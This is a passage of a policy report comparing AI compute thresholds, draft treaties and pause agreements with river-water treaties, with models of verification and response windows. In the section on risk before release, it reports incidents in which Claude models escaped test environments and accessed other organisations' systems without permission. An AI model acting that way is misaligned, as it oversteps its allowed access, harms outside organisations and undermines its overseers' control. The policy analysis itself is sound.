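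The law also helps. Hunting migratory birds is illegal in the United States unless the Fish and Wildlife Service issues regulations allowing it, so hunters lose their season if it issues none. At Glen Canyon, by contrast, the dam keeps releasing water whether or not the advisory group agrees.

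## Which assumptions do AI rules and proposed treaties contain, and which have failed?

The managers of American duck hunting wrote down their competing assumptions and could see every spring which had predicted best. People who write AI rules seldom do this, so readers have to infer from a rule's numbers and definitions what must stay true for it to keep working.

### Thresholds in law

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That comparison is hard to make, and the standard changes as models improve, so Article 51 also uses training compute as a proxy and presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) has such capabilities. A provider whose model passes that threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce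 its risks and report serious incidents.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, so the law rests on the assumption that a dangerous model will come from a company that already has high revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year, and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use.

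New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same 10²⁶ threshold and a minimum compute cost of $100 million. That version also covered models made by distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The legislators had noticed that developers could use distillation to get around a compute threshold cheaply, and they tried to prevent this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

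The figure of 10²⁶ goes back to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report larger training runs to the government. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. The order's drafters evidently thought that the danger of a given amount of compute depended on the kind of model. Owners also had to report computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, which at full speed would reach 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before its thresholds had much time to go out of date.

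### Agreements without a number

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is closer to an ordinary agreement because its parties chose to sign it. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page text with President Trump on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team checks that monitoring, an outside auditor assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee oversees everyone involved.

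None of the Accord's four layers, as Mascellino describes them, depends on a compute threshold or a test score, so the Accord has no number that could go out of date. It assumes instead that companies will find and fix their own failures even when that is expensive. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding.

The US government has also used a relative definition. In August 2026 the Trump administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for developers but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, describes the models it covers as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". If "today" means August 2026, the framework will cover more developers every year as others catch up. If it means the day someone reads the text, the framework will always cover only the leaders, and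 a model as strong as the ones that caused concern in 2026 will eventually fall outside it.

### A draft treaty that bans training

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the strictest limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops AI from becoming more capable but lets people keep using existing models.

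The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Because the limit is in H100-equivalents, it still works when chips get faster.

The ban would have ruled out training several models that the public could already download. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. They chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. They acknowledge that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP will be more capable in later years, perhaps much more, so the draft also restricts research on better algorithms. The thresholds can change during negotiations or after the agreement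 takes effect.

### Does training compute still track capability?

Among models of the same age, those with more training compute are usually more capable, but compute is a much less reliable guide when comparing models built several years apart. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does substantially better than GPT-3 on a broad knowledge test, although both took the same amount of training compute, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends.

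Newer or better models do not always use more training compute, even at one company. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on the later training stages of a smaller model. DeepSeek-R1 seemed to catch up within months with o1, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model, yet its estimated training compute is only 40% of the amount that triggers the presumption of systemic risk under European rules.

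Two explanations for such gains lead to different conclusions about a compute limit. One is better data, including text written by stronger models. DistilBERT, an early model distilled from a larger one, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. A limit that counted only the smaller model's training compute would leave out the compute used to train the larger one.

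The other explanation, from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, is that some improvements save much more compute in larger training runs. The researchers compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern holds for today's much larger models, a cap that stopped developers from scaling up would also deny them some efficiency gains. That would help a treaty, but it would be unwise to rely on this effect, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the researchers extrapolated to 10²³.

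A training threshold also misses gains from running a finished model for longer. However, Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that doing this at a dangerous scale might require large clusters that inspectors already watch.

### What a fixed cap is worth after three years

Suppose the training compute needed for a given capability halves every h months. After t months, a fixed cap of C allows a model that would have needed C × 2^(t/h) when the parties signed. If h is 8, the compute needed halves four and a half times in three years, a drop by a factor of about 23. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would then allow a model that would have needed 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at signing.

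Eight months used to be a respectable estimate of how long it takes for the compute needed to reach a given AI capability to halve. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists it beside two others that imply 6 and 7½ months. More recent estimates are mostly shorter. Researchers typically pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier one, and draw a line through them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this whenever at least three models qualify, which shows how little data there is.

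Epoch AI's newest estimate, Ho's best guess from February 2026, is that the compute needed falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. This puts the halving time, h, at about 3.6 months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a weighted average of 60, or a halving every two months, and a median of 16. The table shows how much the choice of estimate matters.

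| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | h (months) | Worth of a fixed cap after 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end | 2× | 12 | 2× | 8× |
| Older estimate | 2.8× | 8 | 2.8× | 23× |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 3.6 | 10× | 1,000× |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 3 | 16× | 4,100× |
| Epoch AI, high end | 50× | 2.1 | 50× | 125,000× |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 2 | 60× | 216,000× |

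Under the best guess, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would after three years be equivalent to an initial cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, which is higher than any threshold in the laws above. To keep the cap equally strict, the parties would have to divide it by ten every year. Within two years it would reach 10²² FLOP, the level below which the draft treaty does not restrict training.

The limit of 16 chips would also become less effective if training needed less compute. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them, running at 40% of that speed, need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and almost five years to reach 10²⁴, so someone trying to match a banned model in secret would have little hope when the treaty began. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, the same chips could do it in six months with the methods available after one year, and in 18 days with those available after two.

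These figures probably overstate the danger for a treaty that also restricts research, because they describe an industry that is spending heavily on efficiency, and the draft is meant to stop much of that work. Still, for a cap to no more than double in worth over three years, h would have to be at least 36 months. The restrictions would therefore have to reduce the yearly gain from tenfold to about 1.26-fold, and it is hard to see how inspectors could confirm such a reduction.

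The estimates also measure how quickly developers match a capability that somebody has already reached, often using the stronger model's outputs. Going beyond the best existing model with the same compute is harder. The fast estimates are therefore more relevant to the draft's ban, which is set below the leading models, than to a limit set at the frontier. Training models for tests can also inflate these estimates.

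The formula itself assumes that h stays constant. If the gain were tenfold in the first year and a hundredfold in each of the next two, the cap would be worth 100,000 times as much after three years, instead of 1,000 times. The trend itself would then be nonstationary, and no single value of h could represent it.

### How many developers can reach a threshold?

By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 publicly announced models above the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the Longterm Wiki. Many came from the same companies, but the presumption clearly no longer applied only to the most advanced models.

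Fairly ordinary hardware can reach 10²⁵ FLOP. About 3,200 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would do it in three months. They would cost around $100 million at the price Scher and colleagues give for 16 H100s, and a developer could rent them for much less. A threshold ten times higher, such as California's, only delays the problem. Training compute has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, as the Longterm Wiki also reports, and at that rate it takes about 19 months to grow tenfold.

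The number of frontier AI labs has stayed small. The Institute for Security and Technology, which reviewed an OpenAI proposal for federal AI law in 2026, counts roughly five in the United States. But other developers may not be far behind. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

The assumption that there are only a few developers can therefore be true of the current leaders but false of those who can reach a fixed amount of compute. A treaty between the leaders would have time to bring others in, though if the compute needed falls tenfold a year, it would have less time than its negotiators might expect.

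### Risk before release

Many safety rules take effect when a company is about to offer a model to the public. The EU's AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The US agreements described in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) allow the government to evaluate models before public release. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal would make such an evaluation mandatory. But the Institute for Security and Technology points out that the evaluator could not block the release, and that the company could go ahead if the deadline passed before the evaluation was finished.

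Incidents in 2026 showed that a model can do harm before it has any customers. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents. Mascellino reports that the Accord's language about unintended access and its requirement for controls during training as well as deployment followed these disclosures.

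There are further reasons for a treaty to start earlier. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few in a single cluster. Training also leaves copies on many machines, and no one has found a way to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. If a dangerous model exists, a promise not to sell it therefore gives other countries little assurance.

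The assumption that risk begins at release has failed, most clearly because developers now use their strongest models to build the next ones. California's duty to report the risks of internal use fits this evidence better than a rule that applies only once a product launches.

### Who does the research?

Rules that restrict AI research usually assume that people do it. Scher and colleagues propose a research ban verified partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Because few people can advance frontier AI, a government would struggle to recruit them into a secret programme unnoticed. But Barnett, who helped write their draft, warns that restrictions aimed at human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research.

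The best evidence on how far this has gone is the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test results, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

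In the main measurement, which uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's suggestion that this gap may exist because earlier Anthropic scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less to the tests than its rivals do.

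METR attributes perhaps 80% of the present acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

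In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, tries to calculate how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. Cotra treats capability as training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency must grow perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before for total progress to double. Cotra widens this range to between 2 and 3 because AI may not be responsible for all of the speedup.

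Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in efficiency, so a two- to threefold gain in efficiency requires labour to speed up 4 to 9 times. Cotra suggests about 10 times today, because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally estimate 12. The result depends heavily on the equal weighting, since a smaller boost would be enough if labour mattered more than experiments. Self-reports and the volume of code are both weak evidence of a speed-up in labour. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

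Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders therefore can't check the 80% figure, and the study covers only one company. Still, the assumption that humans do nearly all the research would hold only if the figure were far off. A treaty inspector who interviewed every scientist at Anthropic today would learn less about how fast its models could improve than one who did so a year ago.

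The case also shows how hard it can be to tell when a measured threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. With an estimate of 1.9 and an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, the true value could be above or below the threshold. The Colorado River states agree on how much water passes Lee Ferry, but Anthropic and Cotra differ on whether the company has met its threshold. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" it, while Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 15 had crossed a separate warning threshold, although METR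 agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

### A year between reviews

California's yearly review of safety frameworks seems frequent compared with reviews of river treaties. But if Anthropic's progress since October 2025 really was 1.9 times as fast as before, the twelve months after that date would contain almost two years of progress at the old rate.

There was also an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the change around April 2024. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up, apparently because of reasoning models. Several different curves fit the data well, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate. Parties meeting to revise a limit might agree that progress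 had accelerated and still disagree about what to expect by the next meeting.

A yearly review can be too slow for a numerical cap, even when it is enough for a company's plans. On Epoch AI's best guess, the compute allowed under a fixed cap becomes 10 times as effective between annual reviews. Reviews also take time to produce results. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, the United States still had no settled definition of which incidents companies must report. At Epoch AI's estimated rate, the compute allowed under a fixed cap would become 10,000 times as effective over four years.

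### The case for a compute threshold

Compute thresholds still have practical advantages that are hard to replace. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it begins, but cannot test the model until it exists. The EU's two-week notification period can start as soon as a provider learns that a model will pass the threshold, which can be long before training ends.

Compute is also relatively easy to check. AI chips are expensive and specialised, a frontier training run needs thousands of them, and only a few factories make them. Scher and colleagues rely on this to make their treaty verifiable by countries that do not trust each other. Inspectors could count chips and monitor their use without first agreeing on what makes a model intelligent.

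A treaty could instead limit measured capability, but measurement would have to improve a good deal before the treaty could depend on it alone. The Institute for Security and Technology finds that agreed methods for measuring severe risks do not yet exist, and Barnett argues that benchmarks often miss important capabilities.

Compute thresholds also make sense as an easy first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely. The EU uses its threshold this way. A provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite passing 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can designate a model below that figure if its capabilities or reach justify it. DeepSeek-R1's low training compute therefore would not necessarily have kept it out of the law's strictest category, but someone would have had to notice the model and act.

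This defence is convincing for rules that require a report or an evaluation, because an outdated threshold mostly creates extra paperwork for harmless models. It is weaker for a ban, because if efficiency gains let someone train a dangerous model with less than 10²² FLOP, the draft treaty's lower threshold, nobody would be required to examine it.

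## How does AI differ from a river, and how quickly must an agreement adapt?

River treaties and AI rules fail in similar ways, but a lesson from river treaties applies to AI only if the conditions behind it also hold for AI. Rivers and AI differ in who causes the trend, whether a fixed number becomes too high or too low, whether anyone can undo a mistake, and how much the parties can see.

### The parties make the trend

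The parties to an AI agreement produce most of the change they are trying to plan for, whereas states in a river treaty can take more water upstream but cannot control how much rain falls. The acceleration that Epoch AI dates to April 2024 roughly coincided with the leading labs' decision to focus more on reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining. If negotiators had capped pretraining compute the year before, developers would have had even more reason to shift their effort to reinforcement learning, so the cap would have helped make the forecast behind it obsolete.

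AI negotiators can also agree on the capability trend itself, an option river states never had. *AI 2040*, better known as Plan A, is a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group. In it, the United States and China set a ceiling on how capable models may be and raise it together, according to *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post by a contributor to the scenario.

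Each government still controls only its own part of the trend. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. A government that restrains only its own companies must treat most foreign progress as given, much as a downstream state treats the weather. So AI agreements, like water treaties, are fragile when a change makes them burdensome for the party best able to leave.

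### Shortage and surplus

When a river carries less water than negotiators expected, the people who run short complain. A fixed limit on AI becomes outdated as capability grows, even if no developer breaks it, so nobody has an obvious reason to complain. Lake Mead's triggers covered too narrow a range. An AI schedule would also need a wide range, but it would have to extend upward, well past the capability its negotiators expect.

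Proportional allocation transfers less well to AI, because a fixed percentage of growing computing power grows too, while the same percentage of a shrinking river shrinks. The AI Futures Project suggests that US developers might have to spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. If a developer's compute doubled every six months, that 5% would equal all the compute it started with after about 26 months. A fixed percentage can therefore keep rivals in step with one another, but it can't limit how capable they all become. The proposal allows for this by having the government measure capabilities and adjust the shares.

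### Repaying water and recalling a model

River agreements often let a party make up for a year of low deliveries. The Colorado Compact totals flow over ten years, and Mexico can make up a Rio Grande deficit in the next five-year cycle. This works because a later acre-foot can largely replace an earlier one. A developer that exceeds a capability limit one year cannot make up for it by staying below the limit the next, because copies of the model and the methods behind it may already have spread. Averaging periods are therefore a poor fit for any limit meant to prevent a dangerous capability from existing.

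Irreversibility also limits the kind of trial-and-error learning used at Glen Canyon Dam. The parties to an AI agreement can't find the safe limit on capability by exceeding it, but they can tolerate mistakes in inspection methods and reporting forms, which the AI Futures Project recommends trying out early.

Chips are the part of AI that governments can still take back. In a reply to readers of *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project points out that algorithms spread to secret projects but compute does not. Plan A therefore lets compute grow while holding back algorithms, and enforces this through the threat of "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country would put nearly all its data centres within the other's reach, so that either could destroy the other's chips if the other cheated.

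Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* doubts that a government would carry out this threat. Both countries would lose their data centres and would also have to destroy chip factories and robot-run industry to prevent a quick rebuild. The threat to end cooperation on a river has the same weakness. Ansink and Ruijs suggested linking the river agreement to something the other side wants, and this remedy may be more useful in AI than a larger threat.

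### Counting chips and judging capability

Studies of river treaties found no detectable benefit from monitoring clauses. That finding probably doesn't carry over to AI. Neighbours on a river can often see a shortage without a formal clause, but outsiders cannot see how capable a company's unreleased model is.

Counting chips is the closest equivalent to gauging a river. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras, as well as chips that can prove their location remotely. Missing 1% of a river's flow would do little harm, but small gaps in a chip count matter. The AI Futures Project estimates that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval). The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents,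 before allowing for the chance of detection. Running at 40% of peak speed, that many chips would take about half an hour to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow for a whole training run.

Closer inspection can create security risks. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists a trade-off between transparency and security among the challenges, and Scher and colleagues concede that verifying compliance with their draft could leak sensitive information. Inspectors also have to check for undeclared data centres. A country can show them the ones it has declared, but it has no comparable way to show that it has no others.

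### A five-year pause

In Plan A, the two governments make their deal in 2029, when automated AI research is close. They trace existing chips, move almost all of them to data centres that both sides can audit, and raise the ceiling step by step. They pause in 2035, when models are at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. The AI Futures Project recommends this plan but does not predict it. In a reply posted under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, the team estimated a roughly 10% chance that a secret project would reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or degrade badly by then.

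In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) uses a model of the response window to address how long such a pause could hold between rivals who would each gain by cheating. The response window is the time a party has to act after a rival secretly breaks an agreement and before the rival's gain is decisive.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers a leader and a follower that is six months behind. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up instead of six. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which means picking up what the leader has already discovered. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so its contribution shrinks as the gap narrows, from 81% of the follower's progress at first to almost none at the end.

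In a simplified version, the follower's own research closes a fixed amount *a* of the gap each month, and diffusion closes a share δ of what is left. If the gap starts at G, the follower catches up in ln(1 + δG/*a*)/δ months, so faster research (a larger *a*) shortens the catch-up time.

Now suppose that both countries pause. The gap between their permitted models stays the same, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times as much compute makes research twice as fast. A secret project that starts a year into the pause can therefore do its own research twice as fast as one that starts on the first day. Its catch-up time is 8.6 months instead of 12, and for a project that starts after two years it is 5.7 months. Comparing the two countries' permitted models would not reveal this change.

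A fixed standard for inspectors becomes too slow in the same way. If inspectors are sure to find a secret project within ten months, that is soon enough when the pause begins. But if the follower starts cheating in month 12, it overtakes the leader before inspectors find the project.

### When monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth

Gan next considers whether the two governments would pay for enough monitoring. In the example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, and the other gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheater in time, the other country restarts and both get 1.0.

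Suppose inspectors would discover a secret project an average of m times a month, and the response window is w months. The chance that they find nothing in time is e^(−mw). Compared with a race, successful cheating is worth 2.2 more and cooperation 1.5 more. Compliance is worthwhile if e^(−mw) × 2.2 is no more than 1.5, which requires mw to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Halving the response window therefore doubles the minimum discovery rate needed to make compliance worthwhile.

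Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. At that limit, the shortest workable window is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. With a shorter window, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost each country more than it gains from cooperating.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Cost to each country | Gain from cooperating |
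|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both governments would rather race than pay for the inspections.

The required monitoring has only about a 32% chance of catching a secret project in time. That is enough to deter cheating, because a cheater who is caught ends up much worse off than one who had complied, but a government might not accept a 68% chance that a rival that cheated would succeed. By the same formula, reducing that chance to 10% takes six times as much monitoring, which would cost 5.2 at the start of the pause, while the agreement is worth 1.5.

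### What moves the date

The model also gives the last month in which cooperation is supportable when one input changes and the rest stay as they were.

| Change to the example | Last month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
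| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never supportable |

Matched safety research helps by making cooperation safer. In Gan's simulation, it lowers the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the game's assumed 10% risk under cooperation. This raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6, so cheating is less tempting and each government will pay more for monitoring. A window of 5.44 months is then enough. The benefit would disappear if checking the safety research added more than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

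At half the monitoring cost, a window of 3.45 months is enough, so cooperation does not fail at month 31.8. From that month on, the restart scheduled for the end of the example's 36-month pause comes before a cheater could catch up, so the model no longer applies.

### The assumptions behind the dates

Gan acknowledges that the model's inputs have little support. No evidence supports the values it assumes governments place on survival and control. The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote Plan A, the proposal the model tests.

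The game also assumes milder risks than the scenario it is attached to, in which an unrestrained race to top-expert AI carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under that scenario's risks, a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than race, so the threat to race that holds the agreement together is not credible at first. It becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation can then last until month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead, cooperation is worth less and ends at month 0.1. The 18.9-month figure therefore deserves little confidence. The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable, because it follows from growing compute whatever the payoffs are.

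Treating cheating as decisive also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country can use it before its rival reaches top-expert AI. In the example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches top-expert AI first, in month 39.6, after the pause ends.

The main example also fixes the leader's own window, the time the follower has to respond if the leader cheats, at 12 months, even though the leader's compute grows too. If a secret advance by the leader becomes decisive after the amount of progress that originally took 12 months at full speed, the leader's window shrinks faster than the follower's, and the last supportable date falls to month 12.4. Gan leaves out false alarms and the security risk of letting inspectors in, which would make an agreement harder. Gan also leaves out repeated renewals,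 which could make it easier.

### Would Plan A's pause last?

Compute grows more slowly under Plan A than in Gan's main example. Forethought quotes the plan's own figure of 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034 to 2040, which is growth of 1.3 to 2 times a year. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months, which is fourfold growth a year. Other forecasts also suggest that fourfold is on the high side. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written for an earlier scenario, projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year through 2027. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that growth will slow as larger expansions take longer to build.

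However, Plan A would make the two countries much more alike. They raise the ceiling together and publish their algorithms, and China's compute rises from about a tenth of the American amount to more than half of it by 2040. Gan has a separate formula for equal rivals, in which cheating is decisive once it produces a lead of Δ months. Cooperation is supportable until month

d = (1/γ) × ln[(e^(γΔ) − 1) / (e^(6.89γ) − 1)],

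where γ is the monthly growth rate of research speed. With a decisive lead of 12 months and Gan's compute growth, d is 12.4. With Plan A's slower growth, the same formula gives about 22 months at 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, 32 at 0.2 and 60 at 0.1. On these payoffs, then, a five-year pause would last to the end only if compute grew at the slowest rate in the plan. If a six-month lead were decisive, the agreement could not even begin.

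Forethought's estimate is far more pessimistic. It accounts for the growth in compute under Plan A, about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. It also uses the plan's estimate that each tenfold increase makes a runaway advance about five times faster. An advance that would have taken a year would then take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A cheater could also use published algorithms that the agreement had banned, a possibility Gan's model leaves out. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, since Forethought considers a race to superintelligence and Gan considers a follower catching up with a paused leader. But if Forethought is even roughly right, governments would have no time to deliberate.

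Forethought leans toward freezing hardware first and letting software improve slowly. In Gan's model, this would stop the window from shrinking, because the catch-up time falls only while research capacity grows. A serious drawback, which Forethought acknowledges, is that better software is likely to leak to secret projects and would let them do more with the chips they have. The AI Futures Project says a version of Plan A that limits compute is worth working out in detail.

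### Years of talks, months of warning

River parties have taken far longer to revise their terms than the 18.9 months Gan's example allows. The Colorado states still had no deal when their operating agreements expired on October 1, 2026, more than three years after formal work on a replacement began, as Winslow reported in *The states' agreements for the Colorado River have expired* (2026). The United States and Canada began talks on the Columbia in 2018 and have not finished. Even the Colorado's current two-year rules, which CalMatters' *Band-Aid, not a cure* (2026) criticises for leaving states uncertain, would come up for revision too late in Gan's example.

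But revising terms is a different task from responding to a violation, and river agencies can act quickly when they already have the authority. The Bureau of Reclamation, for instance, can change Lake Powell's releases each month without a new negotiation. An AI pause agreement would need to grant at least that much authority in advance, by naming a body that may order a restart and stating the standard of evidence. In Gan's example, each month of delay in restarting shortens the period in which cooperation can be supported by about four months.

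Unlike river states facing a drought, the parties to a pause can know from the first day roughly how fast the response window will shrink, because they install the chips themselves. They could set detection deadlines that tighten on a schedule, from under 12 months at the start to under 8.6 months after one year and under 5.7 months after two, with the time needed for a restart subtracted from each. Like the change in flood control under the Columbia treaty, these deadlines would take effect even if talks on new terms had stalled.

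Much of the work would have to come before the pause begins. By Astral Codex Ten's estimate, the technology for monitoring data centres will take one to two years to prepare. If the parties paused before building it, that could use up most of the 18.9 months. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to start preparing verification measures now. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called for the government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

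## What should a limit on AI be measured in?

Plan A depends on a ceiling that two rival governments raise together, so they would have to agree on a unit for it. A limit in the wrong unit can fail even if everyone obeys it, as happened when Mexico received the volume of water it was owed but the water was too salty. A good unit for AI would track danger, be checkable by rivals, be hard for developers to game, and keep its meaning when developers change how they build models. No candidate does well on all four criteria.

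### Compute in a single training run

Compute is one of the easiest quantities to check. Anthropic describes it as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026).

But the compute used in one training run has become a poor measure of danger. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often far less. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 notes in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold of 10²⁵. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, that change would offset about one year of the decline.

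Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because labs also use it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A limit on all the compute a lab uses for research would be harder to evade than a limit on each training run. But inspectors would have to find out what the chips are being used for, which is harder than counting them.

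### What pretraining loss measures

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the token that actually comes next had probability p, the model's loss on that token is −ln p. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. Pretraining loss is the average loss over text that the model was not trained on, measured before the reinforcement learning stage. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

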